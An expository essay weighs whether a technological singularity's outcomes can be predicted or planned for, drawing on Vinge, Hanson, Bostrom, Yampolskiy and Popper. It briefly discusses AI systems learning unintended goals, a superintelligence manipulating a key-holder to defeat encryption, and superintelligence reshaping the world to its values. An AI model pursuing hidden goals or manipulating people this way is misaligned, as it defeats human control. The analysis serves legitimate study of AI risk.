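# Can the consequences of a technological singularity be predicted and planned for, and is planning pointless if it will happen anyway?

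## What the singularity is, and the two objections to planning for it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, in which progress becomes much faster and human affairs change fundamentally. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought the period might bring immortality or the physical extinction of the human race. Because the possible outcomes differ so much, planning seems like a good idea, but there are two objections to it. Some people hold that nobody can know what lies beyond the singularity, and some hold that it will happen whatever anyone does. Both objections are hard to test until someone states them exactly, and the word "singularity" also needs an exact definition because it has acquired so many meanings.

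### Good's machine and Vinge's thesis

The word "singularity" was used before the theory was developed. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technological change so fast that history seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which human life could not continue as we know it. Vinge reads von Neumann as meaning ordinary progress, with people still doing the inventing.

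The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design still better ones, in a feedback loop that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field.

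Vinge adopted Good's loop and placed it in a longer history. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variations by whether they survive. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. By this analogy, machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

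Vinge also distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed, through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight. His guesses about the post-singularity world rest on the strong kind.

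In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving regularly, often by becoming infinite. Some models of growth have such a point. If knowledge X grows according to X′ = gXᵠ, with g positive and φ greater than 1, then X becomes infinite at a finite date. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave a milder reading, in which a singularity is a place where some regularity fails and the rules change, so that what comes after is less knowable than what came before. Readers have often supposed that he was predicting infinite growth, and have dismissed him because nothing physical becomes infinite. Vinge had already conceded to his critics in 1998 that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name.

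A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. It is hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years or decades. At the extremes Vinge described in the 2005 talk, a soft takeoff is so gradual that people might dispute when it began and ended, and a hard one is over in perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he thought a hard one would be more like an earthquake than a social change and "quite possibly beyond any rational planning".

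That remark makes the usefulness of planning depend partly on speed. Some years earlier, in the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge had divided the future "for planning purposes" into three cases: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by a world with no singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

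### Several claims under one name

Those posts were part of a larger attempt to define the concept. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed in September 1998. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would yield forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. In the posts of Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the concept did not include Vinge's striking opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come.

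The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, made the most useful cut. He pointed out that people were using "singularity" for at least three distinct things:

- Verticality: a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of artificial intelligence that surpasses the human kind.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

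Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but they are separate. Verticality and Superintelligence could both be true while Unpredictability is false. Speed alone does not make a result unpredictable. A demolition charge brings down a chimney in seconds, and the crew knows beforehand where the bricks will land. Whether the arrival of minds better than ours would resemble a demolition is an empirical question, which a definition cannot settle. Bostrom asked what people would say if machines surpassed us and progress became extremely fast, but the results proved foreseeable. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal matter, but one worth clearing up so that people did not talk past one another.

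Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of Superintelligence. That would link those two claims causally, but whether Unpredictability is true would remain a separate question.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who wrote about the same questions, divided the territory differently. He distinguished:

- the Transcension, in which people turn themselves, by augmentation or by copying their minds into computers, into something completely different and unknowable;
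- the Inflexion Point, at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow;
- the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

These differ more than they may seem to. The Transcension is a change in what people are. The Wall is a limit on what an observer on this side of it can know, and it could exist even if the beings beyond it were not especially godlike. Vinge said the Wall was part of what he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey. The Inflexion Point describes a curve that is nearly the reverse of an explosion. In a later paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg writes the curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, r is a growth rate and K is the most that anyone could ever know. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, and after that each year adds less than the one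 before. People who expect an Inflexion Point and people who expect an intelligence explosion may both say they believe in the singularity, but they expect opposite things to happen after it.

In that paper, Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity", including growth that becomes literally infinite (which few people, if any, find plausible) and a crisis caused by society growing too complex. He sorted the main meanings into three groups, a grouping he credited to Bostrom: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of advanced AI, people have used the term inconsistently, and researchers who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend now seldom use it.

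The definition in the opening sentence is useful for discussing planning because it covers fast progress and greater-than-human intelligence but leaves open whether the outcome can be predicted. The claim that nobody can see past the singularity, here called the unpredictability thesis, therefore needs an argument. It is a strong claim because it means that before the singularity we cannot find out anything useful about the world after it, which goes far beyond saying that we don't know much about that world.

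### What a plan is worth

Both objections are about the value of plans, so it helps to say what that value is. Suppose that a process can end in several different outcomes. Each has some probability if people carry out a plan and some probability if they do not. The value of the plan is then

Value of plan = Σ [P(outcome if we plan) − P(outcome if we do not)] × V(outcome) − cost

where P is a probability, V(outcome) is how good or bad the outcome is, and the sign Σ means that one works out the product for every possible outcome and adds up the results.

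Suppose a woman has to catch a train. If she leaves home at her usual time, she has a 30 percent chance of missing it, and a new ticket costs $40. If she leaves twenty minutes early, the chance falls to 5 percent, but she has to wait on the platform, which she would pay $5 to avoid. We can value catching the train at 0 and missing it at −40. Leaving early changes the probability of missing it by 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, which is worth −0.25 × −40 = $10. The probability of catching it rises by 0.25, but this adds nothing because catching it is valued at 0. After subtracting $5 for the wait, leaving early is worth $5, so she should do it.

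Two features of the sum matter later. First, the badness of missing the train gives her a reason to leave early only if leaving early changes the probability of missing it. If that bracket is zero, leaving early isn't worthwhile even if the ticket costs a million dollars. Second, the brackets always add up to zero, because probabilities add up to one. A plan can therefore only move probability from some outcomes to others, and it is a good plan if the shift from worse outcomes to better ones is large enough to justify carrying it out.

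The possible outcomes of a singularity include human extinction and a long, prosperous future in which people still have a say. A plan might be a research programme or a treaty, and it would take money and time that people could have used for other things.

### The two objections, and the argument on the other side

The unpredictability objection runs like this:

1. Before the singularity, nobody can have useful knowledge of the world after it.
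2. To tell how a plan changes the probabilities of the outcomes, one needs such knowledge.
3. So nobody can tell whether a plan makes the better outcomes more likely or less likely.
4. A plan is worth paying for only if there is some reason to think that it makes better outcomes more likely.
5. So no plan for the world after the singularity is worth paying for.

In the formula, the numbers in the brackets may well be large, but nobody can estimate them or even say which are positive. The woman is now in a foreign town with no timetable, and for all she knows, leaving early will put her in the market-day traffic. Vinge's picture of an opaque wall across the future is the classic source for the first premise.

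The inevitability objection is shorter:

1. The singularity will happen whatever anyone does.
2. If something will happen whatever anyone does, no plan changes the probability of any outcome.
3. So every difference in probability is zero.
4. A plan that changes no probabilities is worth nothing, less what it costs.
5. So every plan for the singularity is a waste.

Here the railway has closed the line for the day, so the woman will miss her train no matter when she sets out. Each bracket is therefore known to be zero, and her early start is worth exactly −$5. The first premise of this argument also comes from Vinge, who claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will.

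The two objections are independent, so answering one does not answer the other. An outcome can be predictable but beyond anyone's control, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse to the minute but cannot delay it. An outcome can also depend heavily on what people do, even though nobody can predict the effects of their actions. Vinge compared the people who start the singularity to people who set off an avalanche, since small things trigger even the largest avalanche, but it may not be clear beforehand which nudge is the right one. The two objections are also a little awkward to hold together, because anyone who claims to know that no action will change the outcome is claiming knowledge that, according to the unpredictability objection, nobody can have.

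Other people draw the opposite practical conclusion, sometimes from the same starting point. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who described standing on a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys one goes down, and where prediction becomes impossible. It concludes that people should act before the singularity passes beyond human influence. The fuller case, the urgency argument, is that a takeoff may come soon, people can foresee part of what it might lead to, and what they do beforehand can change which result comes about. Since the stakes are very large and the chance to change anything may end once the takeoff is under way, the argument concludes that the work has to begin now. This requires some foresight as well as some influence, because at least a few of the brackets must differ from zero and people must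 be able to tell whether those are positive or negative.

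## The case that nothing beyond the singularity can be known

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their wildest technology millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable in the near future. In an interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he said of the singularity that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, called this view the "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole that no outside observer can see past. The discussion site LessWrong describes the thesis as the claim that superintelligence will have alien and unpredictable results, in a way qualitatively different from those of other technologies.

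The image of a wall needs an argument to support it. Vinge argued by analogy with goldfish. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since offered a short proof, and an older argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, about scientific discovery, supports the same conclusion. Each of the three establishes something weaker than the image suggests.

### Goldfish and insects

Vinge liked to explain his view with a time machine. If you brought Mark Twain to the present, you could explain our world to him, and he would catch up in a day or two. You could never do the same for a goldfish. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they arrived. Superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, would put us in the position of the goldfish. Written out, the argument is:

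1. A goldfish can never understand the human world, however patiently someone explains it.
2. Superhuman minds will stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. So we can never understand the world that superhuman minds will make.
4. Nobody can predict anything useful about a world that they cannot understand.
5. So nobody can predict anything useful about the world after the singularity.

Hal Finney, a programmer, disputed the idea that prediction needs understanding. In *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Finney (1998) made the goldfish analogy harsher by using insects instead. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it is no surprise that they don't understand us. For a fair comparison, he turned to something insects do have, a built-in model of the world that leads them to flowers and away from predators. He asked whether that model works on humans,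 at the level of detail it attempts.

Finney thought that animals can respond to people fairly well without understanding them. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, and it is right to flee because some people chase butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. By the same reasoning, we might predict a few simple things about posthumans, as the list's members called the beings that would come after us, without being able to follow their thoughts.

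This breaks the link between understanding and predicting that the goldfish argument depends on, but it is not very comforting. The butterfly can avoid a hand with a net, but it cannot foresee a farmer's decision to plough up the meadow, which matters more to it. Insects also got their good habits from natural selection, over many generations in which the badly adapted ones died, and we would not have generations of trial and error before a singularity.

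### The exchange of 1998

Hanson (1998) replied the same day, in *Re: The Singularity*, that this was "a nice analysis". By September he had collected the thirteen commentaries on Vinge's concept, and his own attacked the claim that superhumans will be to us as we are to goldfish. That claim assumes that minds can be ranked and that each creature finds anything far above it completely incomprehensible. Hanson thought the sciences of mind suggested instead that the big divide is between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted systems, which cannot. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans crossed that divide when they acquired language, he argued, so we should be able to grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than ours. He added that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups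 already understand things that no single member does.

Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, made a similar point using computers. A computer with a lot of memory can handle problems that a small one cannot, but both are the same kind of machine, while a wristwatch is a different kind. He saw no evidence that anything exceeds us in the way a computer exceeds a wristwatch. He relied on the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

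These replies weaken the analogy, but they leave two gaps. The first is that "enough time and memory" may be more than anyone has. An explanation that takes a thousand years to read is no use to a person, even if every sentence is clear. The second is that Hanson relied on a flattering view of language, which *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, a 2022 essay, disputes. It describes human language as "horribly limited", and human thought as limited with it.

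The second gap is that Hanson and Sullivan mostly defended the claim that someone could explain the posthuman world to us, while the unpredictability thesis is about what we can find out beforehand. Twain could have understood a microwave oven in an afternoon, but that would not have helped him foresee one in 1880. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in his commentary that being able to understand something does not necessarily mean being able to predict it. Bostrom noted that we may also be able to predict things we cannot understand. If we knew that future beings would arrange all the matter they could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible, we would know something very important about their world, even if we could not imagine what their pleasure felt like. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, and we could still usefully predict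 much of what they do.

Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, gave a different reason why nothing beyond it can be known. He argued that when people imagine the future, they change a few things and keep their ordinary expectations about the rest. Those expectations come from regularities that ultimately depend on evolution, physics at the scale of everyday objects, and how mortal creatures compete and cooperate. He thought superintelligence would override all of these. He concluded that anyone who makes an argument about life after the singularity should be able to program that argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

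This demanding test is good for catching lazy forecasts, such as a story in which godlike machines still work office jobs, but some arguments might pass it. Yudkowsky himself predicted, in the same commentary, that human civilization would not survive the change. If he had good grounds for that, people could know the most important fact about the post-singularity world in advance.

Vinge replied to each commentator and noted that they most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, he wrote, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He now defended a milder claim, which he still found very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could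 understand higher ones in a general way.

Vinge still found the strong claim intuitive, but he said that several of his reasons for it depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially analogies with distributed systems (computing spread over many connected machines). Those reasons are awkward support for the claim that nothing can be known about superhumans, because they rely on knowing something about them.

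He also explained why he had become more sympathetic to Hanson over the previous five or ten years. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part not much deeper than ours but enormously more complicated unconscious processes. From the outside, it would look a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We can imagine such a creature fairly well, although we could not reproduce its hunches.

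Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans told off anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft.

The open discussion on the mailing list began the same month. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly picture what our descendants might become over a billion years. He still found Vinge's position radical because it suggested that changes on that scale would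 probably take only a few years. The disagreement had moved from whether people could know anything about the future to how far ahead they could know it.

Michael Lorrey, a member of the list, proposed that the singularity is really a horizon. As people become more intelligent they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might see it that way, but he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person is still there, looking ahead. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, which is so large a change that it seems wrong to say the embryo has merely been enhanced. Even if Vinge was right about who will be around to understand the later world, that does not show that people today can find out nothing about it.

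Vinge ranked several scenarios, an exercise he called "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff first, in which the intelligence would arise from a great many small processes spread across a network. He put no singularity second. Two other scenarios tied for third. In one, technology amplifies people's own intelligence. In the other, which he called "Metaman", people and their machines grow together in a very gentle takeoff.

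The top two scenarios are very different, so Vinge was very uncertain about what would happen. The ranking is also mostly about routes to the singularity, and someone could consistently rank those while claiming to know nothing about where they lead. But Vinge also wrote that, while his basic position left the form of the posthuman environment completely open, he regarded some of the scenarios people had speculated about as more likely than others.

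Vinge later went back to his earlier position. After he had left teaching, he told Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In the 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people and repeated his goldfish comparison. Neither remark answers the objections made in 1998.

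### The proof that nobody can predict a smarter mind

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to do without analogies. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if we know the goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
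2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The proof shows at most that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. The person in the proof has to match the superintelligence on every decision, because otherwise nothing follows about how smart that person is. Similarly, a patient who could predict what a doctor would prescribe for every disease and every patient would be as good at prescribing as the doctor, but a patient doesn't need that skill to predict that the doctor will prescribe an antibiotic for a bacterial throat infection.

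Yampolskiy accepts this limit. Unpredictability, he writes, does not mean that statistical prediction can do no better than chance. He also points to a way of measuring it, the theory of Bayesian surprise, which compares what an observer believed before an event with what the observer believes afterwards. In a simple case, where the observer sees for certain which of several things has happened, the surprise in bits is

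Surprise = log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability that the observer had given to the thing that happened. Suppose that the doctor might prescribe any of four drugs. A patient with no idea gives each of them a probability of 1/4, and the surprise is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whichever drug it is. A patient who had the same infection last year gives 0.7 to the drug that worked then. If the doctor prescribes it again, the surprise is only about 0.5 bits. On this measure unpredictability comes in degrees. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that the surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. A rule like that describes a fog that thickens with distance, and there is no point at which it turns into a wall.

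It is also questionable whether predicting a system's decisions requires being as smart as the system. Someone who is not clever at all might run an exact copy of it on the same inputs and read off its decision. This would not help us much before the singularity, when there is no such system to copy, but it shows that a predictor need not be as smart as the system.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy cites a claim by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs except by running them. This property, called computational irreducibility, sounds like a stronger barrier because it holds however smart the observer is. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy also cites, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. They found that the large-scale behaviour of even irreducible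 systems can be predictable if one describes larger blocks instead of single cells and leaves out the small details. This shows that a system can be partly predictable even when its details are not, though it does not prove that civilizations run by superintelligences have predictable large-scale behaviour.

LessWrong gives the same argument with the same limit. Someone who knows a superintelligence's goals can reasonably expect it to reach them, without knowing how, but they must first find out what the goals are. In an essay on whether anyone can predict AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers may believe that it has learned to solve mazes, until it gets hold of some red paint and starts painting the ground, because it had really learned to like red. So Yampolskiy's proof does leave room for predicting results, but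 nobody can do so without knowing something about the machine.

A broader case for pessimism does not depend on the proof. Yampolskiy quotes a worry that a smarter agent may know facts that we don't, and may win by methods that we would not recognize as promising even if someone showed them to us. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain, and we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The usual reply is that we know much more in some fields than in others. Chemists know enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Nobody could be that confident about the limits of human psychology, where people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another.

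### Knowing today what we shall discover tomorrow

Popper was not writing about superintelligence. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he was arguing against people who claimed to have found laws that fix the future course of history. His argument can be put like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who knew it today would already have discovered it.
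3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it.

Popper's argument extends easily to the singularity. If superhuman minds make discoveries much faster than we do, the growth of knowledge will influence nearly everything that happens afterwards, so his argument seems to apply to nearly all of it.

But the second premise is only about the content of a discovery. A government that will hold a census next year cannot know the exact result now, but it can know roughly when the result will come out and that the population will not be ten times last year's estimate. Similarly, people may be able to foresee that someone will solve a problem without foreseeing the solution. Popper said that his argument does not refute every kind of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

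People can also discover now that some things will never be possible. Nielsen's example was the quantum cloning device, a machine that would copy any unknown quantum state. In 1982 physicists proved that quantum mechanics forbids it, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is right, no superintelligence will build that machine, but a superintelligence might find that our physics is wrong.

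Popper supported his second premise with the claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar idea to argue that people cannot predict whether an advanced AI system would be safe:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
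2. If there were a procedure for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could apply the procedure to itself and predict the results of its deliberation with certainty.
3. So there can be no such procedure.

They defend the first premise with an example about dinner. A scientist who knew enough about your brain might work out whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille. You could not save yourself effort by using that method, because the calculation would take much more work than choosing. The second premise depends on the prediction procedure being simpler than the system, so that the system can run it.

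The argument is weak because it applies only to predictions made with certainty. It does not rule out a procedure that is right 95 times in 100, since that would not let the system know its own decision before making it. Most useful predictions are of this kind. For example, when a bank predicts whether a borrower will repay, neither the bank nor the borrower knows for certain.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize a related argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, which starts from a result in computing. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. An AI could run another program and start hurting people if that program stops. A general method for telling which AI systems are safe would have to determine whether the other program stops, so no such method can exist. But the same reasoning proves that no general method can tell whether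 a program will behave like a calculator, and engineers still build reliable calculators. People need a method that works for the particular system they are dealing with, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it is up to the builders to show that they have one.

### How much ignorance is left

At the end of the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter, another commentator, joked that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. The joke is a fair test of the unpredictability thesis, because if nobody can know anything useful about the world after the singularity, no method of forecasting it is better than flipping a coin.

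Nielsen had made the same point seriously in his commentary, arguing that an event is predictable if we need not give all the possibilities equal probability. Nobody was certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world dominated by artificial intelligence. The predictions may be much less reliable than those we are used to, but we can at least try to exclude some possibilities.

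Giving one outcome a higher probability than another is a low bar for prediction. A split of 51 to 49 percent clears it but may not be worth acting on. What counts as equal also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are survival and extinction, equal probabilities give humanity a one-half chance of surviving. If they are flourishing, surviving in misery and extinction, equal probabilities make that chance two thirds. Total ignorance cannot support both numbers, so a person who knew nothing could not even say that the chances were equal. A better question is whether any evidence should change our initial probabilities, whatever they are. The laws of physics provide some, and so would anything we learned about the machines' goals.

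Nick Szabo, a computer scientist whom Hanson had invited to comment in 1998, later questioned what was new about an unpredictable future. If a singularity is just a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He added that futurists are bad at predicting the future anyway. Alexander Chislenko had similarly argued in the 1998 exchange that nobody has a good model of how modern civilization develops, so for most people the point of unpredictability has already arrived.

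One of Szabo's readers replied that people can predict a good deal about markets and the weather. Share prices have tended to rise over the long run, and scientists who disagree about global warming differ by only a few degrees. With the singularity, the reader argued, we don't even know whether there will be humans afterwards. That is a fair reply to Szabo, because not knowing whether humans will exist is a much greater uncertainty than not knowing tomorrow's share price. But the reader's examples also show that people can know the overall pattern without knowing the details. For example, we can predict that next July in Oslo will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day.

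The arguments that nothing beyond the singularity can be known support only a weak thesis. People before the singularity cannot know which discoveries superhuman minds will make or predict each of those minds' decisions. They may also be unable to imagine what life will be like for whoever is there, and their forecasts will probably be worse than those they make about ordinary technology. The strong thesis, that they can have no useful knowledge at all, also requires that whatever hides the details hides every broad feature of the outcome. Neither Yampolskiy's proof nor Popper's argument establishes this, and by 1998 Vinge himself had only an intuition to support it.

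## Predicting results without predicting the steps

An outcome prediction is a forecast of how a process will end, and people can sometimes make one without being able to follow the steps. The usual example is chess, where a formula gives each player's chances of winning. If outcome predictions work even for minds much smarter than ours, we could know important things about the world after the singularity without knowing what those minds will discover or decide.

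### Chess and the drive to the airport

Chess players have ratings that rise and fall with their results. Under the Elo system, if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so over a hundred games the weaker player can expect to collect about one point.

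The weaker player still cannot reliably predict the stronger player's next move, for the reason given in Yampolskiy's proof. The measure of surprise from the last section shows how much less predictable the move is than the result. If we ignore draws, a win for the favourite has a surprise of log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits. If there are 30 legal moves and the weaker player has no idea which is coming, the next move has a surprise of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

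Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the regularities behind our ordinary expectations would not survive the singularity. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained how a person can know the result of a process without knowing the steps. His example was the belief that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for both players, because he could only look for the best move himself. He concluded that the belief is about the final position, which will probably be a win for Kasparov.

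The essay followed *Expected Creative Surprises* by a day. Yudkowsky also distinguished the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator that year, in a line Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph. If Kasparov chose his moves at random, each would be just as hard to guess, but he would lose.

Yudkowsky's other example was a friend who drives him to the airport through a strange city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The first condition is easy to overlook, but nobody can predict where a capable agent will end up without knowing what it is trying to achieve. For example, a grandmaster who wants her six-year-old son to beat her will lose, and anyone who forecasts the game from her rating will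 be badly wrong.

Some readers were unimpressed. One pointed out that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another, commenting on the later rerun of *Belief in Intelligence*, made the same point about coins. Nobody can predict one fair toss, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will fall between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time.

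These readers were right that outcomes can be predictable even when no mind is involved. This happens whenever something stops the details from affecting the result. With coins, the details average out, and with the pinball, the table slopes. The friend who is driving corrects for problems, taking another road if one is closed. One reader compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C, which keeps the room's temperature predictable although nobody knows when the heating will come on. Correction also explains why greater ability can make a result easier to predict but the steps harder.

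Chess is an unusually easy case, though. Everyone knows what counts as winning, and a player's rating summarizes many earlier games, while no superintelligence has a record. More intelligence also helps only where there is room to do better. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. So the chess example shows that we can predict outcomes in principle, but to do this for the singularity we need to know something about what superhuman minds could do or would want.

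### Limits that hold for any mind

Physics limits what superintelligences could do, whatever they wanted. Besides the quantum cloning device, Nielsen's 1998 commentary discussed faster-than-light signals. If special relativity is right, anyone who could send such a signal could also send a message into the past. There is no evidence that this can happen, so a superintelligence very likely could not send faster-than-light signals.

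The speed of light limits how fast the effects of a singularity could spread. If one began on Earth today, then in 100 years nothing it produced would be more than 100 light years away, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, which would expand as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

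Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge circuit from a compressed description of it. A computer can solve it given enough time, but the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen thought that neither we nor a superintelligence could solve even modest-sized cases in practice.

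Limits like these can help a planner. If two people encrypt a message with a random key that is as long as the message, and use the key only once, nobody without the key can work out the message, however intelligent they are. But a superintelligence might persuade the clerk who keeps the key to hand it over, so the planner can rule out one attack without knowing whether the secret is safe.

Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had described were "arguably not so interesting", and was not sure anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop. The limit set by the speed of light is compatible with both human extinction and a long, prosperous future. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster needs to know something about what the new minds will try to do.

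### The track hypothesis

Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people might be able to predict this, because people would build the first superintelligence. His argument can be put as follows:

1. The people who build the first superintelligence will determine its values, unless they make a serious mistake.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. It will have advanced enough technology to make the world conform to its values.
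4. So the world will settle into the state that contains as much as possible of whatever the builders valued.

He called this the track hypothesis. The future has a number of tracks, one for each value that influential people might plausibly hold when the time comes. Once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. To predict the end, we would only have to work out what the builders will value, and people are used to working out each other's values.

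Yudkowsky disagreed in the same exchange. At the time, he thought superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. If so, their values would depend on the truth about morality and much less on what their builders wanted. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt a worthy goal. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

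Bostrom acknowledged that even if we knew which value would win, it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most of it. He also accepted that the builders might give the machine values they did not intend, and he said only that "maybe" the future could be divided up in this way.

The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values ends up in charge. Sandberg doubted that the owner of any single technology would gain unlimited power. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not control their development worldwide. He expected superintelligence to arrive in a similar way, after plenty of earlier research and among competing groups. If several superintelligences with different values had to bargain, the result might not maximize any of those values. Bostrom suspected that there might be no such competitors, but he thought economics would help predict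 their behavior if there were.

His exception for serious mistakes matters most. By studying the people who build the machines, we can predict a lot about the future if accidents are rare, but little if accidents are normal. In the second case, we need a method that works without knowing the machine's goals.
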